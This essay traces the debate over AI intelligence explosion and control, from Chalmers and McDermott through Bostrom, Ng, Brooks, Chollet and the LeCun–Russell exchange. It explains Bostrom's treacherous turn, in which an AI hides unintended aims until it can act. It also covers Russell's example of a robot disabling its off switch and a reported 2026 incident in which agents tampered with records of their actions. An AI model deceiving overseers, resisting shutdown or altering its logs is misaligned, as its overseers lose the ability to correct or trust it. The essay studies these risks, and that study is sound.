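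Selman's account suggests that the unpublished rationale for researchers' comfort in 2009 was probably that the whole problem seemed far away. In his account, they changed their minds because capable AI seemed closer. He cited no new argument about whether self-improvement compounds or whether AI systems acquire unintended aims. If researchers had been comfortable because they expected self-improvement to run into diminishing returns, progress in machine vision should not have affected them much.

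Selman found no agreement on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 could physically contain dangerous experiments, but AI researchers could hardly restrict a technology such as face recognition, which already existed and had many uses. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behavior or a separate AI module that monitors a system while it runs. Two panelists, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, co-signed a warning in 2026, while two others, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, later became public skeptics.

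### Chalmers numbers the premises

In 2010, a year after the interim report, Chalmers gave skeptics a more exact argument to answer. He set it out in premises so that opponents could see which one they had to deny and what denying it would cost them. He used "AI" for a system of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

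1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He added the condition that no "defeaters" occur, by which he meant disasters, deliberate prevention, or a lack of interest in building the next system. Because of this condition, he did not have to argue that developers will hand AI research over to machines. He concluded that superintelligence will exist, but not that people will lose control of it, so his argument covers the capability and acceleration premises.

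He supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

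The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible because, as he pointed out, better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. The third premise depends on the assumption that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence. Good had left out this assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

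Chalmers thought it was a shame that academics had neglected the idea of an intelligence explosion. Few people had appreciated Good's paper when it came out, and most later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In his reply, Chalmers counted about 15 that endorsed the idea or leaned toward it, three that were mildly skeptical and about seven that rejected it. Eight of the contributors were AI researchers, and he counted only two of them, Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, as thorough skeptics. These counts are weak evidence of what the field thought, because the editor had invited many of the contributors and several of them were already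 working on general or self-improving AI.

By Chalmers's count, only three of the seven who rejected the idea engaged with his arguments in detail, although he had numbered the premises. He was not a neutral judge, since the arguments were his own, but he described and answered the objections of all seven.

### McDermott's objection

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale who had worked on AI since the 1970s, gave the most substantial reply from within the field. He denied the third premise, arguing first that improvements will reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last, a possibility Good had not ruled out. Chalmers replied that his definitions already excluded such a series, because they required each system to exceed the one before by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is 5 points on some scale of intelligence, 20 steps add at least 100 points.

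Chalmers was right about the logic, but his answer doesn't explain why every system should be able to take another full step. The definition doesn't guarantee this, and McDermott could have objected on that ground. Chalmers accepted that a critic could question it, and that the answer depends on the proportionality thesis.

McDermott's second point was that no method is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he made this argument about direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, and added that breakthroughs in hardware are discontinuous and unpredictable. Chalmers answered that he needed extendible methods only for the second premise, where a small improvement on human-level AI is enough. He expected the progress from there to superintelligence to come from more intelligent systems repeatedly finding new methods, not from extending a single one.

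McDermott also stated his objection mathematically. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the size quadruples the time. Many problems in scheduling, routing and design belong to a family called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is tractable in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. McDermott called a method of self-improvement extendible if each round produces a program that can solve, in tractable time, all the problems of a certain size in an NP-complete family, with the size increasing from round to round. He argued that if P ≠ NP, no extendible method exists.

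Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, answered this in a book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They agreed that P probably does not equal NP but denied that it matters here. An intelligence explosion requires a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve these problems efficiently in every case either. For example, a program that plans a van's route through 500 addresses is better at the job than a human dispatcher if its routes are 5 percent shorter, even if neither can find the shortest route.

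Muehlhauser reported that he had sent this rebuttal to McDermott, who agreed with it. So at least one mainstream researcher disputed a specific premise, gave a reason, and conceded the point after a reply. Muehlhauser did not think the rebuttal answered everything in McDermott's paper. When a reader pointed out that McDermott had also questioned whether existing methods could be extended far enough, Muehlhauser cited Chalmers's reply. Because of a misunderstanding with the editors, the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper.

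Chalmers's arguments for the third premise were suggestive at best. He argued that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed, and that evolution was unlikely to have come close to the limits of possible intelligence. McDermott had himself granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. But even if intelligence far above the human level is possible, it could be hard to reach, and each improvement could be harder than the last.

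Chalmers also argued that even if no algorithm could be much better than the human brain's, speed and numbers alone would come close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would have to think about 160 million times as fast as they did. A bigger problem is that most of the project's money went into building and running plants to make uranium and plutonium, and thinking faster does not make a plant run faster. The same problem applies to AI research wherever progress depends on experiments and hardware.

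A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose a "superteacher" is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. Chalmers took the parody seriously. A defender of the original argument has to show that designing AI is different from teaching, which means defending the proportionality thesis.

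Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on that thesis. This may be a little unfair to Aleksander, who, in Awret's summary, argued that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability, which is an objection to that thesis. Chalmers replied only to Aleksander's other arguments, that human-level AI is far off and that designing a greater intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Neither side offered measurements of how much harder improvements get, so neither could take the argument much further.

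The few commentators who wrote about control mostly took the explosion for granted. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would hold back more powerful ones until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence, so a more advanced rival would probably exist by the time it was ready. Roman Yampolskiy analyzed how to confine an AI system and thought that people should never release one. Hanson proposed legal contracts between people and machines. Chalmers replied that people might have little to offer the machines, which might have little reason to respect human law. Goertzel and Yampolskiy were both AI researchers, so part of the field was already working on the failed correction premise. But McDermott, the field's most thorough skeptic in the symposium, thought environmental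 catastrophe and nuclear war were more important topics.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a blogger with no academic position, emailed researchers to ask what they thought about risks from AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the project to 2011 through 2013, and *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. Most worked on AI, but the list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

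Kruel's questions covered most of the argument. He asked respondents by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI. He also asked for the probability that such a system would modify itself to reach vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, and the probability that badly done AI would cause human extinction. Finally, he asked whether researchers should solve safety before trying to build such systems. The answers below come from the four researchers in Kruel's *QA with experts on risks from AI 2* and from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

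| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Human level to vastly superhuman within five years | Extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 90 percent | 0.01 percent this century |
| Shane Legg | 2028 | Could be very fast or impossible | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", soon after human-level AI |
| Hector Levesque | No idea | "Good" | "Low" |
| David Plaisted | No idea | "A far out possibility" | Expected people to take safeguards |
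| Peter Bentley | Depends on the definition | "It won't happen" | "*Extremely* unlikely" |

Nilsson, a founder of the field and a former AAAI president, accepted the premise that the AAAI panel had seemed to doubt. He gave a 50 percent chance that a human-level system would become superhuman within days. He defined human level as the ability to do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. Yet he put the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand. The two estimates are consistent, though some readers found them incongruous, because people could keep control of an explosion, or lose control without dying out. Nilsson must have thought that the systems would have acceptable aims, that people would correct them, or that humanity would survive a loss of control, but he did not say which. He called his answers "maybe hasty", recommended an article by Omohundro and thought that awareness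 of the risk was lower than it should be.

Several others pointed to how far off advanced AI seemed. Plaisted said he had long been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI still seemed so difficult. Levesque said there was little concern because the technology was well behind what people had once predicted. This argument about capability was fair at the time, but it gets weaker as the technology improves. Levesque said that once a system could read as well as a ten-year-old, he would expect human-level AI within five years.

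Bentley called the question about self-improvement "rather silly" and said that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. But he also argued that an intelligent computer would be friendly, because humans are so dangerous that only a very stupid machine would get in their way. This argument fails once a machine is capable enough not to fear people. Even before then, a machine that avoids conflict because it would lose is not necessarily friendly, and it has a motive to hide its aims.

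Pat Hayes, a pioneer of knowledge representation, put the chance of rapid self-improvement at zero. He said that nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification, and that a learning program is the same program after it has learned something. "When we learn, we get more informed, but not more intelligent," he wrote. Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studied the brain, rejected the explosion for nearly the opposite reason. In a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence consists largely of experience and training, which take time however good the software is. The collection replied that a machine could run many copies of itself and share what each of them learned. That would let the machine gather experience faster, but it wouldn't help when the machine has to wait for the result of a single long experiment.

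We can't infer from Kruel's interviews what AI researchers in general believed. He did not publish how many people he emailed, so readers can't calculate the response rate, and Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never replied. His email said the answers would appear on LessWrong, a blog whose readers were already worried about AI, and this may have attracted some researchers and discouraged others. Readers there also criticized the questions. For example, "badly done" AI meant any self-modifying AI that nobody had proved to be safe, and one reader feared that such loaded wording would make researchers less open to serious arguments. Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, replied that he had twice asked the blog's readers for improvements and had changed the questions both times.

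The interviews show that researchers with similar expertise disagreed about almost every step, and that some of them gave reasons when asked. Legg was the most worried of the five in the table, but he was no more certain than the skeptics about acceleration. He thought that people who understood the first human-level system would probably scale it up before it improved itself, and that even the best possible algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more computing power. He also doubted that anyone could do much abstract work on safety before knowing what such a system would look like. He still ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century and thought the field was paying it too little attention. But he worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, companies and governments might already be in an arms race.

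## The public dispute after Bostrom's book, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the argument about losing control of AI reached the general public. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, noted that the book became a bestseller with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Journalists began asking AI researchers whether they agreed, so several of the field's best-known answers are remarks in interviews. The reasons behind them take some searching to find.

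### Bostrom's formula and the treacherous turn

Good had never said how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to make the next one. Bostrom put the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power grows with the system's ability, and how fast it improves depends on how recalcitrance changes.

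Suppose a system has a capability of 100 points, its developers supply 10 units of effort a month, and each extra point takes 5 units. The system then gains 2 points a month. Now suppose it takes over the work and supplies effort in proportion to its capability, so 20 units a month at 200 points and 40 at 400. Its monthly gain depends on how the effort needed per point changes:

| Effort per point, each time capability doubles | Monthly gain at 100 points | At 200 points | At 400 points |
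|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Doubles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadruples | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the effort per point halves, the first doubling takes 25 months, the second takes 12.5, and capability becomes infinite after 50 months, much as in Solomonoff's model. If the effort per point doubles, the system keeps improving itself at a steady 2 points a month, without an explosion.

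We can't tell from the formula which row describes AI. Bostrom's historical evidence came from computer hardware, where he said that roughly constant design effort had doubled capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objects, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, that the effort had been increasing all along. If so, each doubling took more effort than the last, which is evidence for the lower rows. Thorstad's argument is stronger here, but it shows only that the history of chips is poor evidence for low recalcitrance in AI software, not that recalcitrance there is high.

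Bostrom also added to the failed correction premise. Suppose a system has an aim that its developers didn't intend, and it can predict that they would retrain it if they found out. If it has a 1 percent chance of getting its way by acting against them today and a 90 percent chance in two years, it does better to cooperate until then. Bostrom called the moment it stops cooperating a "treacherous turn". Before that moment, it passes the same tests as a system that shares its developers' aims. Passing a test is evidence of good aims only if a system with bad aims would probably fail. Wiener had warned that people might not know in time when to turn a machine off, and Bostrom gave a reason why the machine might keep them from knowing.

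To do this, a system would need an aim that extends over years, an understanding of its own situation, and enough skill to hide the aim from the start. A system that acquired these abilities one at a time would probably reveal its aim at some point. Bostrom answered that developers would fix the failures they could see, accidents would become rarer as systems became smarter, and people would conclude that smarter systems were safer. The early failures he expected would therefore give a warning, but people might misread it.

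### How far away it seemed

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. In an interview published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but working on it now would not be productive.

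Ng gave reasons for the line, though people often repeat it as if it were all he said. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and his example was machine translation between English and Chinese. Systems had been trained on far more parallel text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm had to be very different. His reply was therefore a reasoned answer to the capability premise, or at least to the claim that anyone should plan for it soon.

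Ng gave another reason in his answer to the Quora question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, which HuffPost republished. Nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs examples that people have labeled, and labeled data is limited. He found learning from unlabeled data exciting, and wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough but "none of us can predict when there will be one". This is hard to reconcile with his estimate of hundreds or thousands of years, since he couldn't know the breakthrough was centuries off if nobody could predict it.

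Ng was right that supervised learning on labeled data would not be enough, but an alternative came within a few years, sooner than he expected. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary unlabeled text, and it could translate, summarize and answer questions without separate training for each task.

He also described the worry as a fear that software would turn evil, and said that most people he talked to didn't think AI was on a path to sentience. Neither Wiener's bottle factory nor Omohundro's chess player is evil or sentient, so this part of his answer did not address the misdirection premise.

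Whether a problem is too distant to work on also depends on how long the solution takes. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points out that safety methods might take even longer to develop than superintelligence. In 2019, Russell replied to the Mars comparison that a closer one would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng would presumably have replied that he didn't yet know how to do anything useful, a doubt that Legg had shared. That doubt was reasonable when Ng gave his interview in 2015, but useful work turned out to be possible by 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgments about which of two behaviors is better. Developers later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions.

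In March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that Ng didn't object to people starting committees to study the matter, though he didn't want to be on one. But in his Quora answer, he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom".

Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and another former panelist, tried to gauge opinion across the field. In March 2016, AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose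 more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

Etzioni reported these results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had not asked whether it was a threat. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that respondents who chose that answer were not worried. Russell had chosen it and was worried. Bostrom himself thought that surveys of experts gave too little weight to late dates, and he wrote that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close.

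Dafoe and Russell were right about this, because a person can expect a danger in 40 years and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change. They noted that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 percent of the experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also pointed to a survey by Bostrom that had asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited researchers who responded to it saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

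Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study nuclear meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. Again they had the better argument, since a technology's benefits are no reason to think that an accident won't happen. Their historical example is weaker. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible, but they chose it because of how it ended, so it doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

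Etzioni's survey offers a reasoned answer on the timing of superintelligence, but it gives no grounds for the claim in the headline. His published response in November 2016 didn't turn the dispute into an exchange of arguments. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that scientists should assess claims about risk with data, and said of the remaining differences that "time will tell".

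The 80 fellows have been right so far on the part of the question that can be tested. By March 2026, ten years had passed without a system that was much better than the best people in practically every field, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in its models' research judgment. The period that 7.5 percent of the fellows chose has just begun.

The poll was also part of a dispute over who could speak for the field. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that articles on the subject kept quoting the same few skeptics, and he listed distinguished researchers who took the prospect seriously. They included Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. The list disproves the claim that no real AI researcher was concerned, but it doesn't show how common the concern was. It also includes people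 with different views, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to replace people as the dominant intelligence and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

Alexander thought the two camps hardly disagreed. He wrote that skeptics kept insisting that human-level AI was nowhere near and that a ban on AI research would be idiotic, and he thought the leaders of the AI risk movement accepted both points. Goertzel (2015), however, in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers. AI researchers who read the book that way had reason to feel threatened by it.

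### Would it come as a surprise?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, addressed more of the premises than Ng or Etzioni had. Brooks (2017) listed seven mistakes that he thought people make when predicting the future of AI. A shorter version appeared in MIT Technology Review as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017).

On capability, Brooks observed in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He concluded that programs that rewrite themselves to become better AI researchers were a long way off. This was a good argument at the time because the observation was specific and true, but it stopped holding around 2021, when OpenAI's Codex could write short working programs from English descriptions. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies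 that build them.

Brooks warned against assuming that exponential trends continue. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate, a $400 iPod would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone had 256. The growth had stopped because people had room for all their music and photos. Brooks thought deep learning's success was likewise "an isolated event" that took 30 years to develop, and that no law determines when the next one will come.

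The iPod example is a fair objection to Solomonoff, whose predicted infinity depended on computing getting cheaper at the usual rate. It is weaker against Good and Bostrom, who expected growth to change, regardless of the earlier trend, because machines would take over the research. The iPod trend stopped because buyers had all the storage they wanted, and that reason doesn't carry over easily to AI, since companies have not run out of uses for more capable systems. Researchers also kept getting better results from deep learning by training larger networks on more data, so "isolated event" turned out to be a poor description of its success.

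Brooks was least convincing on misdirection. He argued that the standard example, a machine that turns everything into paper clips, could not exist because a program smart enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. It probably would, but a swindler also understands that his victims suffer and takes their money anyway. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a system can have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any final goal, and Brooks gave no reason why understanding people's wishes should make a machine act on them.

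Language models now support a better version of Brooks's argument. Human writing gives them a detailed understanding of what people want, and developers can train them to use it. The models rarely take an ordinary request as literally as Wiener's machines did. Crude misunderstandings are therefore less likely than many people expected in 2017, though this still depends on how the models are trained.

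Brooks also dismissed the idea of proving mathematically that an AI system has the right goals. He said that even large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, and that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". He overstated the first point, since a team in Australia had announced in 2009 that it had proved seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, correct. But that team could check the code against an exact specification, and nobody has an exact specification of what people want, so Brooks's conclusion about AI systems was sounder than his example.

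Brooks's argument about surprise bears directly on Bostrom's treacherous turn. He said that films often show today's world with a single new machine in it, and that people who fear AI make the same mistake. Long before any evil superintelligence, he argued, there would be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, preceded by "really grumpy machines" and, before those, merely annoying ones. People would change the technology and the world along the way. He accepted that there might be challenges but denied that they would be sudden.

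If Brooks is right, people will get many chances to correct AI before they need to. So far, events have mostly fit his description. AI systems have misbehaved in ways that people could see and study, including in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, well before any of them could take control of anything large. But the agents in that incident also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, behavior that would make later warnings harder to see. Brooks also assumed that AI would go from annoying to dangerous slowly enough for people to respond, which contradicts the acceleration premise.

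He had a legitimate complaint about the other side. When he questioned the risk, people told him that he didn't understand how powerful AI would be, which is a statement by the standard used here. "That is not an argument," he wrote, since nobody can refute a claim about a technology with unknown properties and no limits.

Both sides often made arguments that didn't address the other's reasoning. Yampolskiy collected terms that skeptics had used for people concerned about AI, including "fearmongers" and "luddite". He also called some skeptics deniers, by analogy with climate change deniers, and appealed to a scientific consensus in the AI safety community. People mostly join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement is weak evidence. Yampolskiy suggested that AI researchers have a financial interest in denying the risk, which may well be true, but it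 doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

### Chollet and the limits of self-improvement

In late 2017, François Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet was known for Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. He had less formal standing in the field than Brooks or Ng, but unlike them he directly challenged the acceleration premise. He argued that intelligence depends on its environment and that self-improving systems progress linearly in practice. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes much of the essay and answers it almost paragraph by paragraph.

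Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular problems. Yudkowsky replied that some problems occur more often than others in the real world. His example was a coin that has come up heads 1,000 times in a row. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the next toss would still be 50-50, and no method could predict it better than chance. But in our world such a coin is almost certainly biased. A simple rule due to Laplace estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads plus 1, divided by the number of tosses plus 2, which here gives 99.9 percent. This rule works for coins with any bias, and a person can also spot patterns such as alternating heads and tails, so both are more general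 than a program that can predict only one coin.

Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, because the theorem, though true, would equally imply that people can't be more generally capable than octopuses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose post *Quickies* had already criticized the essay, called the theorem trivial and said that Chollet fell far short of the standard for showing that something is impossible. Aaronson also thought the essay made some valuable criticisms, and that Kurzweil was just as overconfident in the other direction.

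Chollet then argued that a brain is useless without a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its major problems. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a smart person in the same circumstances.

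Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs experience but denied that getting it must take a long time. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had just taken three days to learn to play Go far better than any human, by playing against itself without studying human games. He also argued that differences among people tell us little about the possible range of intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. The smartest chimpanzee's inability to build rockets, for example, is no evidence that humans can't build them.

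The comparison with chimpanzees refutes Chollet's inference from IQ. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence, because a computer can simulate millions of games of Go and immediately determine who won each one. Most research has to wait for experiments, however fast the researcher thinks. So Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on an environment matters a good deal where the environment responds slowly.

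Chollet's main argument compares self-improving AI to science. He says science is the closest thing we have to such a system, because people use its results to do more science, yet physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before. He argues that when one part of such a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. In an AI Podcast interview titled *François Chollet*, he accepted that self-improvement is real and denied only that it usually leads to an explosion.

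Chollet overreached when he wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the world economy has done roughly that for a long time. But on the rate of recent scientific progress, Yudkowsky wrote, "I broadly agree". He blamed human bureaucracies and expected a single unified agent to avoid the problem. He gave no evidence for this, and an obvious alternative is that discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would slow down machines too. Chollet had the stronger case on the point that matters most for acceleration, but he claimed to show that an explosion was impossible and showed at most that it needs a special explanation.

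Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times as fast. If the researchers did the same work as before, that speedup would be possible only if waiting for computers took up no more than about 2 percent of present research time. If it took up half, progress could not double in speed. Yudkowsky expected them to run smaller and quicker experiments instead, so his estimate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues found that question still open in 2026.

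In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives people great influence, but thought that scientific progress had been accelerating, because computers help physicists and physics helps people build computers. Barak saw no use in treating algorithms as a new species. But he wrote that he was "with the alarmists" in worrying about deploying technology that we can't predict and that could do great harm.

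Ed Felten of Princeton made the linear argument more precise in January 2018 on the blog of CITP, the university's center for technology policy. Over more than 30 years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs had improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly. Felten supposed that designing machines might be similar, with the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence score of 10 million would then improve only seven times as fast as one with a score of 10. Intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and there would be no explosion.

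Felten claimed only that it was plausible that machine design works this way, and that believers in an explosion had to show otherwise. His argument was better than Chollet's because he named the exact quantity in dispute, but his choice of scale weakens it. A player rated 100 Elo points higher should win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiply those odds by 1.8 again. When a player's Elo rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. To know which scale matters for AI research, we would need to know how much faster a better system produces the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

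Some of Chollet's beliefs about AI were out of date within a few years. He wrote in 2017 that existing AI was specialized in "extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories. A single language model now writes programs, translates, and answers questions about law and medicine. AI systems also later passed ARC-AGI-1, a test Chollet designed to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a remark quoted on Willison's weblog, Chollet called it the simplest test of its kind that he could have made, and said that failing it meant an almost complete inability to adapt. These advances don't refute his argument about bottlenecks, which doesn't depend on how narrow AI was in 2017.

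### The robot that fetches coffee

Leading AI researchers had their most direct argument of these years in the comments on a Facebook post. In 2019, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals but nobody needs to give a machine. When LeCun posted the article, Russell replied. Yoshua Bengio, who had just shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text.

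Russell answered with a small example of instrumental convergence. He described a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between situations and collects rewards. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot has no hatred or built-in instinct for survival, but it will press the button however small the chance of being switched off.

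Zador asked why anyone should think attacking people is the best way to get coffee. People might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. In the example, if pressing the button gives other people a 5 percent chance to stop the robot, the robot's expected reward is only 0.95, so it does better to leave the person alone. And an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of hurting anyone. Russell replied that he was talking about the model as he had defined it, and that people also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

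Russell and Zador were each right about the question they addressed. Russell showed, as Omohundro had with his chess player, that lacking a survival instinct is not enough to make a machine safe. Zador showed that a machine's reason to resist being switched off can be outweighed. Neither showed how often this would happen in practice. A later post, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, called the discussion historically important but not very illuminating, and expressed doubt that many people had changed their minds.

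LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He said that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He gave five reasons for confidence:

- Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective.
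- They would also include a way to add new terms when unexpected problems came up.
- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

The first reason is correct for one cup of coffee but not for a robot with a standing order to keep the office supplied. The last depends on a rule for which LeCun gave no evidence, and in computer security a specialized defender who has to protect everything can still lose to an attacker who finds one gap. The last reason also assumes that people can trust the second machine. That was apparently Russell's worry when he called the idea of robot guards "frankly terrifying". LeCun replied that the guards would be like police and have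 authority only over other AI systems.

The main disagreement was about safeguards and updates. Suppose the designers subtract 100 from the robot's reward if it harms a person. It will no longer press the button. But if it can jam its own off switch without hurting anyone, doing so again raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 1, and the designers have to notice this and add another term to the reward. LeCun thought they would. He compared this to carmakers fitting brakes because cars without them would kill people. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also asked why anyone would build machines that don't share our values.

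"That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell answered. He said developers usually give a system a fixed objective and assume it is the right one. LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and found out only afterward. LeCun called the story unremarkable, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as societies do with laws.

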